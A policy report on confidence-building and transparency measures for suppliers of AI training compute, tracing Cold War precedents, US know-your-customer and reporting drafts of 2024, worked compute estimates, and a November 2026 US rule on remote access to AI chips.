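# Confidence-Building and Transparency Measures for Suppliers of AI Training Compute

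## Confidence-building measures and the suppliers of training compute

A confidence-building measure is an agreed or voluntary step that reduces mistaken fears between states, usually by sharing information or allowing observation. Diplomats developed the idea for armies during the Cold War. Training compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train AI models, now causes similar unease, because a government that cannot see how much a rival has must guess what models the rival will build. Unlike soldiers and tanks, most AI chips belong to companies rather than states. States can therefore exchange information about training compute only if the compute suppliers (the companies that provide chips, servers, data-centre space or rented capacity) share that information, or if somebody else can observe the compute.

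*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the UN's standard definition of such measures as planned procedures for preventing hostilities and escalation, lowering military tension and building trust between countries. The measures are not legally binding, although Puscas notes that states which abruptly drop a long-standing practice meet stern political reactions. Puscas sorts them into transparency (exchanging data, giving notice, hosting visits), cooperation (contact points, consultations, training) and constraint (such as a cap on the number of large military exercises in a year). The parties have to develop the procedures jointly, so a rule that one government imposes on its own companies is not a confidence-building measure.

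### From the hotline to the Vienna Document

In their *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a telegraph line between Washington and Moscow, with a radio circuit as backup. The terms were symmetrical, with each side giving the other four sets of telegraph equipment free of charge and maintaining the line on its own territory. The agreement did not require either government to reveal anything about its forces. Kennedy (1963) described it as limited but practical, a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The two governments used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

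In the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), 35 states agreed to announce any military manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The notice had to give the purpose, the types and numbers of forces, the area and the expected dates. All of this was voluntary. States would also invite foreign observers, but the host decided how many could come and under what conditions.

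The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification, meaning checks that do not depend on the declarer's word, and the Vienna Document of 1990 built a yearly routine around it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), the participating states, now 57, give one another annual data on their military organisation, manpower and major weapons. They announce activities that involve at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, and must invite observers to those with at least 13,000 troops. Each year, each state accepts up to three inspections of military activities on the ground. It also hosts between one and 15 evaluation visits to check the data it has provided, depending on how many units it has. Inspectors still may not enter certain sensitive areas, according to the OSCE's own summary, *Ensuring military transparency*.

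Russia suspended its part in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and left the arrangement permanently that March, after invading Ukraine, according to the German Federal Foreign Office in *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, reports two Russian justifications. The head of the Russian delegation complained that the Czech Republic and Ukraine had stopped sharing data with Russia but would still receive Russian data. The defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, had argued earlier that without trust a verification mechanism becomes a source of intelligence. Shoigu's argument suited Russia during the war, but it has merit, because an accurate list of units and equipment can help a neighbour choose targets as well as reassure one. Compute suppliers can raise the same objection about competitors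 and hackers.

The refusals were informative too. When Russia turned away Latvian inspectors in January 2022, Latvia's defence minister said this raised suspicions that Russia was hiding the scope of its troop movements. Other states kept taking part, and fifty had submitted their data for 2023 by February of that year. Four more submitted theirs late.

### Publishing, reporting, exchanging and controlling

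Debates about AI chips tend to confuse four arrangements that affect a rival state in quite different ways. Suppose a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity over a network, has rented 50,000 chips to one AI developer.

The provider could publish the figure. This is public transparency, and a foreign ministry can read the figure as easily as a journalist can. The provider could instead report the figure in confidence to its own government. A rival government then learns nothing, and may grow more suspicious if it knows that such reports exist. In a reciprocal exchange, the provider's government would pass the figure to the rival government and receive the same kind of figure in return. Under export control, a government decides whether the customer may have the chips at all. Sellers may collect a great deal of information about buyers, but that information goes to the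 controlling state, and the purpose is to deny the technology to somebody.

Only reciprocal exchange matches the measures in the Helsinki and Vienna documents. Publication can work as a unilateral version of them. Puscas counts national strategies on military AI as an early form of confidence-building, because a state uses them to tell others how it intends to behave. Confidential reporting is better seen as groundwork, since a government cannot declare to others what it does not know about its own companies. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, who file yearly declarations, have had a similar problem. Puscas attributes some of the incorrect entries to poor coordination between national agencies, not to an intent to deceive.

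### What earlier work on AI proposed

In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list what the participants came up with:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
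- system cards and similar documents, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated material
- joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults
- table-top exercises
- the sharing of datasets and evaluations

The list does not include reporting by compute suppliers. Shoker and colleagues discuss hardware only under verification, where they observe that efforts to detect the misuse of AI across borders have focused on restricting hardware because software spreads too easily. Their example is US export controls on semiconductors, which they note are "not necessarily confidence-building measures". They also doubt that the controls can prevent misuse, because states can get around them with better algorithms and openly available models, and because restricting access does not address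 how a state behaves with the technology it already has.

The workshop's list may avoid compute because a count of chips comes close to stating capability directly, and Shoker and colleagues say capability is what states least like to reveal. They argue that AI companies are willing to share safety research because they can separate it from research into performance. A chip count is much harder to separate. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, classes data exchanges and verification agreements as measures that deal with capabilities, and hotlines and structured dialogues as measures that deal with behaviour. Most of the measures on the workshop's list deal with behaviour.

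Measures of behaviour also have weaknesses. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the US defence secretary. System cards are hard for outsiders to verify, and Shoker and colleagues point out that an adversary may have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. An unchecked statement about chips would have the same problem.

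At a UNIDIR workshop in late May 2024, delegates from every UN regional group scored ten suggested measures on both political acceptability and expected impact, from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The table gives the average scores from Puscas. Where a measure had two versions, the scores are listed in the same order as the versions.

| Suggested measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies: commit to writing one; share good practice | 3.7; 3.6 | 3.3; 3.2 |
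| AI safety: exchanges between national experts; a new international mechanism | 3.1; 2.8 | 3.3; 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons: publish the method; fund training | 3.0; 3.3 | 3.3; 3.4 |
| Military-to-military talks: on scenarios that may escalate; on uses other than weapons | 3.4; 3.3 | 3.5; 3.4 |
| Civilian research on AI safety and security: national support; exchanges between scientists | 3.3; 3.5 | 2.8; 3.2 |
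| Agreed principles for particular high-risk applications | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Publishing good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Non-proliferation and misuse: national mechanisms; international expert meetings | 3.3; 3.5 | 3.3; 3.4 |
| A UN group of governmental experts on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas treats the scores as illustrating the views of the states that took part. Differences of a tenth of a point probably mean little, but some gaps are larger. States liked writing their own strategies, which requires little of them, and were least enthusiastic about new institutions. On legal reviews, they preferred paying for training to publishing their own methods, which may indicate how they would receive a request for data on computing capacity. They were not asked about such a request, because none of the ten measures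 involves compute suppliers. The closest measure is non-proliferation, and its options were stronger domestic mechanisms and meetings of experts. However, one participant suggested learning from discussions of export controls, and another wanted more interaction with industry.

Companies have sometimes acted without waiting for states. Puscas describes how talks on outer space stalled over the balance between transparency and national security, and how commercial operators then developed their own best practices, or "unofficial CBMs", to protect their investments. This approach may not apply as well to compute suppliers. A satellite operator may lose a satellite if it does not know a neighbour's orbit, but a cloud provider faces no such immediate loss when a competitor keeps its chip count secret, and may benefit from keeping its own count secret.

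Later proposals come closer to addressing compute. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that states draw on the Vienna Document for measures on military AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices fitted to AI chips that could confirm claims about a training run, including how much compute it used. Developers could use these devices informally, outside any treaty, to show one another that they are following the same norms, which would reduce the pressure on each to break them. The paper acknowledges that the devices give no information about data centres that lack them or about secret data centres.

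The United States and China have only a limited diplomatic channel for discussing such measures. Pandey (2026) reports in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that 35 of 85 countries at a February 2026 summit endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI, and that the United States and China both declined. The South China Morning Post reports in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) that the two countries agreed in May to hold a formal dialogue on AI. Brookings advises modest expectations in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. It recommends that technical experts begin by exchanging information regularly, without bargaining, and that the two countries make firmer commitments only once some trust has returned.

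### Who holds the compute

The Vienna Document deals with military units that each have one owner, one commander and one nationality. AI hardware is rarely so simple, because a different company may be responsible for each layer. The glossary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes these layers. An AI chip sits with its memory on a circuit board called an accelerator, several accelerators go into a server, racks of connected servers form a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters.

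Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Companies such as Micron and SK Hynix supply the memory. Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build servers. Digital Realty and similar landlords lease out space with power and cooling in data centres they own. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud providers, while CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are at the end of the chain. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres, rents capacity to others and trains the Gemini models.

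The length of the supply chain makes trust difficult even before anyone declares anything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states would both rely on to check each other's AI work. The states would need confidence that none of the companies behind its chips, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a hidden vulnerability. According to the paper, building that confidence could take years of collaboration.

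A single cluster can have a different owner, operator, financier and user. At the campus in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in 2024, the developer Crusoe built the first phase using bank loans and a joint venture with investors, including the asset manager Blue Owl Capital. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and runs them as part of its cloud, and OpenAI uses the capacity. The same chips could be counted three times if the landlord, the operator and the user each declared the site to a government, and would be missed if each left the declaration to the others.

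Information about training compute is divided among several companies, just as ownership is. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and to which first buyer. The landlord knows how much power the building draws. The cloud provider knows which customer has which servers and for how long, and the developer knows what the chips are computing. These companies may also answer to different governments, and the customer may be in yet another country, using the chips by remote access, meaning over a network without possessing them.

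### What a supplier can count

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, arithmetic operations on real numbers. It is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

If 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, achieve 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

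A cloud provider can supply some of the figures needed to estimate training compute without the customer's help. It knows how many chips were rented and for how long. The chip designer's specifications list peak speed, but a declaration would have to name the number format, because many AI chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The provider may not know what share of the peak was achieved, which depends on the developer's software. It also may not know how much of the rental was spent on training, since the chips in a 90-day rental may have been used to answer users' questions for half that time. The developer may also have split one training run between two providers, each of which saw only its own part.

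The provider can therefore honestly declare only a ceiling, which in the example is 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. This is of some use to a worried government because it rules out the worst guesses about that cluster. But an observer in a data centre can't count FLOP the way an observer at a military exercise counts tanks. Observers can see chips, power and time, but linking those to a particular training run requires either the developer's cooperation or some technical substitute for it.

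In 2013 a UN expert group on outer space suggested a way to test a confidence-building measure, which Puscas reproduces. It asks who carries the measure out, what they do, why, when and how, and then puts the same five questions about the proof that they have done it. For compute suppliers, with companies standing between the states, the questions need some adapting:

- Who tells whom what? A report from Oracle to Washington and a report from Washington to Beijing are different measures, even if the number in them is the same.
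- Can the recipient check it with evidence that does not come from the declarer?
- Is it reciprocal, so that the other state's suppliers disclose something comparable?
- What do ownership, jurisdiction and commercial secrecy prevent the supplier from knowing, or from passing on?

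## US plans for cloud providers to identify customers and report training runs, 2023–2025

A cloud provider's bills record which customer rents which chips, and for how long. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, Microsoft and the US government all tried to make this commercial information available to the state. The government drafted two sets of rules, one about the foreign customers of cloud providers and one about companies that train the largest models or hold the largest clusters. Neither set was final when a new president revoked the order behind them, but by then officials had worked out who would report, what they would report, how soon, and who could read the reports.

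### From measuring compute to knowing the customer

In 2020, AI developers had no agreed way to measure how much compute a project used, so outsiders could hardly check a developer's claims about it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure the compute used by a single project in great detail and report whether others could adopt its methods. Outsiders would still have had to rely on developers' own measurements.

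By 2023 attention had moved to the suppliers of compute. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for AI rules inspired by banks' know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. Egan and Heim (2023) developed the idea into a scheme for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud providers would identify any customer whose use of compute passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers that matched the government's high-risk profiles. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which providers could work out from the chip-hours they billed. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

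Export control was part of the motive from the start. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over a network, and US providers didn't have to check who they were. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, which a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023, because US providers would lose market share and China would be pushed to build its own capacity. They also thought rental had an advantage over sale, because a cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time, while an exporter can't take a chip back. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the scheme was as much about controlling Chinese companies as about the safety of AI models.

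Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave providers four roles:

- security: protecting models and data from theft
- record keeping: storing information about customers and their use of compute
- verification: checking who customers are and whether their work matches what they have declared
- enforcement: limiting or cutting off access when a customer breaks the rules

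They compare these roles to the duties of airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some people. Reporting to a government is separate, since a provider could keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it. Record keeping and verification are the useful roles for a worried foreign state because they produce facts about compute, while enforcement only determines who may use it.

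### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers already have most of the information a regulator would want about a large training run, apart from its content. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
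|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it, with false details |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, with a loss of efficiency |
| Server | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, with a loss of efficiency |
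| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

The provider can also tell from its network layout which of a customer's chips could have trained one model together, because two servers that cannot communicate at high speed are unlikely to be working on the same training run.

Workload classification means using power, traffic and similar signals to try to infer whether a provider's chips are training a model or doing other work. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run (one at or near the largest scale of its time) to stand out because it would occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular communication between servers and little internet traffic. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, and the classifiers recognised AI work across ten types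 of model with 95 per cent accuracy.

That figure probably overstates how well the method would work in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even at the same accuracy, a provider that classified 200 large rentals a year would get about ten wrong, and each mistake could mean an unfounded report to a regulator or a missed training run. The signals also change as training methods do. For example, in reinforcement learning a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so part of the training looks like ordinary use of a model.

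A customer can try to hide a training run by using unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient software. Heim and colleagues point out that this wastes compute, which is expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. The expense may not deter a government-backed customer. They therefore suggest using the classifier as one of several checks. The provider first verifies the customer's identity and asks what the chips are for, then uses the classifier to test the answer, and investigates further if the result is uncertain.

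A provider cannot tell from power or traffic data whether a customer trained on biological sequences or ran a particular safety test. It would need to see code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They see some promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify facts about a computation without exposing the rest of it, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested these for this purpose in commercial use.

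### Foreign customers: the January 2024 draft

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. One of its provisions told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published the draft rules three months later as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

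The draft also carried out the older Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which dealt with foreign hackers who rent US servers, attack from them and move on before investigators arrive. Half of the draft therefore had little to do with AI. Every US cloud provider, however small, would have needed a programme for identifying its customers. Providers would collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. For corporate customers, they would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. They would keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account, and certify each year that the programme was up to date.

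The other half dealt with training runs. A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. It could not escape the duty by avoiding the facts, because the draft counted as knowledge an awareness that something was highly probable, including awareness inferred from wilful ignorance. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner and give:

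- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and completion dates
- the type of chip and other information on training practices
- the measures protecting the trained model from theft, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years

BIS had to decide which company would report when several were involved. In one of its examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on computers in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report it and the landlord doesn't, which prevents double counting. In another example, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model.

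However, the draft rules left a gap abroad. They did not count a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider, because commenters had argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order. The rules did cover independent foreign resellers of US cloud services indirectly, by having them report to their US supplier. The supplier would pass the report on and would have to suspend any reseller that kept breaking the rules.

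### Large models and clusters: the September 2024 draft

Executive Order 14110 also required some companies to report to the government even if they were not cloud customers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models had to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information on whether US industry can support national defence.

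BIS first used this authority on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed regular reporting in a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any covered training run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions. In each of the seven quarters after a report, the company would have to either report new activity or confirm that there was none.

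The two drafts compare as follows.

| | January 2024 draft | September 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US cloud providers and their US resellers; foreign resellers through their US supplier | US companies, and people in the United States, that train large models or hold large clusters |
| About whom | Foreign customers | Themselves |
| Threshold | None fixed; the Commerce Department would publish technical conditions and update them | A training run above 10²⁶ operations; a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with links faster than 300 gigabits per second |
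| First report | Within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it; a reseller's report reaches the department within 30 days | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Follow-up | 15 days to answer questions or correct errors | 30 days to answer questions, 14 to complete an answer, 7 to clarify one |
| Confidentiality | Providers keep customer records secure and limit access to staff who need them | The government may not disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to national defence |

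The executive order set the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, along with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS planned a separate survey for those models. The order also set the minimum network speed for clusters at 100 gigabits per second, which BIS proposed raising to 300. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

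Under the January draft, a company could have to pay $250,000 per violation (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, and a person who broke the rules wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would work only if someone noticed false reports. The draft required providers to certify that their reports were true, and BIS asked for comments on whether to require audits of their identification programmes. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises, but the September draft relied on written questions.

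The drafts also covered different developers, so officials could rarely have used one set of reports to check the other. They would usually have had only the provider's report on a foreign developer and only the developer's own report on a US one. Heim and colleagues had recommended that providers keep records on large domestic customers too, so that the government could compare a developer's report with its provider's bills.

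### A rental of 20,000 chips

Suppose that a customer rents 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The bill shows 28.8 million chip-hours, and the formula for training compute gives a ceiling:

20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is just over the September threshold. If the customer's software achieved 40 per cent of the peak, the actual figure would be about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the threshold. The customer would need to achieve 97.5 per cent of the peak to reach the threshold, which is unrealistic for a run of this size.

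The provider might conclude that it had nothing to report. But a customer who trained with 8-bit numbers would cross the threshold at 49 per cent of the hardware's peak 8-bit rate, and the bill does not show which format the customer used.

Heim and colleagues call a figure like the first one a theoretical compute budget. The provider can narrow it with hardware measurements, such as counters that record how many instructions the chips have executed. If the provider can't read the counters, power draw helps, although it isn't proportional to the work done. Even good measurements give only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because some of the operations may have served other purposes.

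If the customer were foreign, a cautious provider would probably have reported the rental under the January draft, which covered transactions that could result in a large training run. This assumes that the department adopted the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The provider would then have had to estimate the number of operations, which would have required either hardware measurements or the customer's help. If the customer were American, the provider would have had nothing to report, and the customer would have had to notify BIS only if its run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

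Nobody would have reported the hardware either, because the 20,000 chips have a combined peak of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a fifth of the threshold for clusters. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit, and the draft did not specify which format to use. The 20,000-chip cluster could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 146 days at 40 per cent of its peak. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that a threshold this high would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models, but thought it would still help the government find the companies that mattered most.

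### Split runs and private data centres

A customer can also stay below a threshold by using more than one supplier. It could train a model for 6 × 10²⁵ operations at one provider, then copy the half-trained model to another and train it there for the same number of operations. The total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, but each provider's records would show a run well under the threshold. Bank customers do something similar, called structuring, when they split a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic report.

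A single provider can see some signs that a customer is splitting a training run across providers. Heim and colleagues suggest recording how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a customer who rents enough chips for a reportable run but leaves early may be finishing it elsewhere. Traffic in and out of the data centre can also indicate that outside machines took part. But customers move large files and end rentals early for many ordinary reasons. To be confident, providers would have to compare records, which would mean telling competitors about their customers. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what antitrust law would allow.

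Under the January draft, a provider with no reason to suspect that it was hosting part of a larger training run would not have reported its part. The government therefore would not have received every provider's records, which it could have used to add up the parts itself.

Heim and colleagues give a reason to worry less about developers splitting training runs among providers to avoid reporting. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much training compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would have to split its run among more than ten providers. Few providers have enough chips for even one part. This argument is good for developers aiming for a full generational step, but much weaker for a run of twice the threshold, which three providers could handle. It also requires the government to keep raising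 the threshold as models grow, which leaves more and more large runs unreported.

Developers with their own data centres pose a different problem. When Google trains a Gemini model on its own chips, no outside supplier has a bill to compare with the developer's account. The developer and the provider are the same company, with the same reasons to understate what it is doing. Heim and colleagues see a milder form of it in close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, where both sides profit from fast progress.

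A know-your-customer rule can't reach such companies, so the order's separate duty on holders of clusters was important because it applied to hardware whether or not anyone rented it. Heim and colleagues also recommend spot checks, whistleblower protection, and a register of sales and transfers of advanced chips. Officials could use the register to compare a company's declared clusters with the chips it had bought.

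### Objections from industry

In 2021, the Commerce Department first asked for views on customer identification and received 21 comments. The comments predate the plan for reporting training runs, but most of the objections in them also apply to it.

Many commenters expected the costs to be substantial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the January draft would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate covers 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably sell no cloud computing. In the high estimate, more than four-fifths of the cost comes from running and updating the identification programmes. Handling reports on training runs and from foreign resellers accounts for $15.2 million. BIS allowed 20 minutes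 for a report on a training run, which seems too short for a form that covers four years of security breaches, but few customers would ever need one. The cost objection is therefore much stronger against identifying every foreign customer than against reporting the largest training runs. BIS responded by letting providers design programmes to suit their own risks, adopt another provider's programme, or apply for an exemption from the identification rules if they had good safeguards against abuse.

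Privacy was the next concern, especially under European data protection law. BIS answered that the law either did not protect the information or made exceptions for collecting it, and it dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers. Heim and colleagues add that European law protects people far more than companies, and that the customers who train frontier models are a few large companies. Their argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the January draft also asked for payment card numbers and for the internet address and time of each administrative login, which can identify individual employees. European judges had already struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States, so a third dispute was quite possible.

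Contracts were an obstacle to reporting because providers promise customers not to look at their code or data. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep this promise, rely on the billing and hardware records they already collect, and state clearly in their terms of service how they will use them. These records would not have covered everything in the January draft. Providers generally do not know how a customer protects a trained model or whether it has suffered a breach, so their contracts would have had to require customers to tell them. BIS also acknowledged that ending a contract with a foreign reseller could be difficult, and asked for comments. For training reports, it proposed that the provider first notify the reseller and give it a chance to correct the problem.

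The last objection was that restrictions would drive foreign customers to companies with headquarters outside the United States. Some commenters predicted this in 2021, and in 2023 a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications criticised the plan to identify all foreign customers partly for this reason. Egan and Heim reply that most cloud providers were American, which gave the United States influence over the market, and that it should persuade its partners to adopt the same rules. Heim and colleagues go further and consider a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to members with adequate oversight. They concede that this could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in making such chips. The commenters' concern was reasonable as long as other countries had not joined these efforts.

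### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the reports on training runs in the January 2024 draft, but an order on hackers that Trump had signed in 2021 still provided a basis for identifying foreign customers. The Defense Production Act, which supported the September 2024 draft, remained in force, but BIS no longer had an instruction to use it for quarterly reports on AI. BIS had carried out only one part of the plan, the mandatory survey of January 2024.

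As of late 2026, the federal government's approach to frontier models is largely voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the 2026 Executive Order 14409 as an attempt to expand voluntary oversight of these models on national security grounds without licensing them or requiring advance approval. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access moved the question of who owns a foreign cloud customer into export control.

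### How the plans looked from abroad

If both drafts had become law, foreign governments would have received none of the reports. The January draft might well have alarmed them, because its reports would have described what their countries' companies were training, when they expected to finish and how well they protected the result. The draft would also have let the Commerce Department restrict the accounts of particular foreign persons, or of customers in a whole country, if they used US cloud services for cyberattacks.

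Foreign officials would also have had reason to doubt that Washington would use the information only for safety. Heim and colleagues note that states have strong incentives to misuse such access, and cite examples from both the US and China. In 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to demand data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked. In the September draft, BIS said openly that it wanted to know whether US developers could supply the defence industry with advanced models, and whether the government should stimulate their development. A rival government could read this as preparation for an arms race.

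The drafts did give foreign readers a little information. Anyone could read the thresholds and BIS's estimate that no more than 15 companies exceeded them, which suggests how concentrated the US industry was in 2024. The list of large clusters, with the location, holder and computing power of each, would have been more valuable because it would have given Washington information to exchange.

Heim and colleagues describe one way to extend domestic reporting into exchange between governments. US providers would report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, on condition that those governments shared some of the information with Washington. The proposal is mainly meant to resolve privacy disputes between allies, but it is the only part of these plans in which another government would receive information. Extending it to China would be much harder. Under the confidentiality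 terms of the September draft, a US president could have shown Beijing what a company had reported about its clusters only after determining that keeping it secret was contrary to the national defence.

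## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

The 2024 drafts would have made US cloud providers report on their foreign customers. In November 2026 BIS tried to get similar information through chip sellers. Under its new rule, a seller that wants to ship AI chips to a data centre abroad has to find out who rents computing power there and who owns those customers.

The rule targets Chinese companies that rent, in other countries, the advanced US chips they cannot buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand fell in China, it rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which began to appear among the ten largest importers of AI chips. US authorities are investigating one company in this trade, the Singapore firm Megaspeed, for possible export violations. Megaspeed, which has data centres in Malaysia, says its business is lawful. ETV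 Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so BIS can enforce it while still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the original text on 3 December.

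### When a sale needs a licence

The central provision is a new section, 744.24, of the US export regulations. It concerns companies with headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in one of those places. Below, "restricted companies" refers to both groups.

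A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip speed used in US export controls. As in the January 2024 draft, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is highly probable. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

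The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sites count together if a physical or digital network lets them operate as one pool of computing power. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by running 500 chips in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia as a single cluster.

Lawyers differ in describing how the rule counts customers' access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS adds up the access that restricted companies receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access by a single company. If BIS adds up use across customers, a data centre with a hundred small Chinese customers has to check every customer.

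The rule also covers access through an intermediary and changes of use after delivery. If a data centre bought chips for Japanese customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer and the data centre needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale notes that this duty applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

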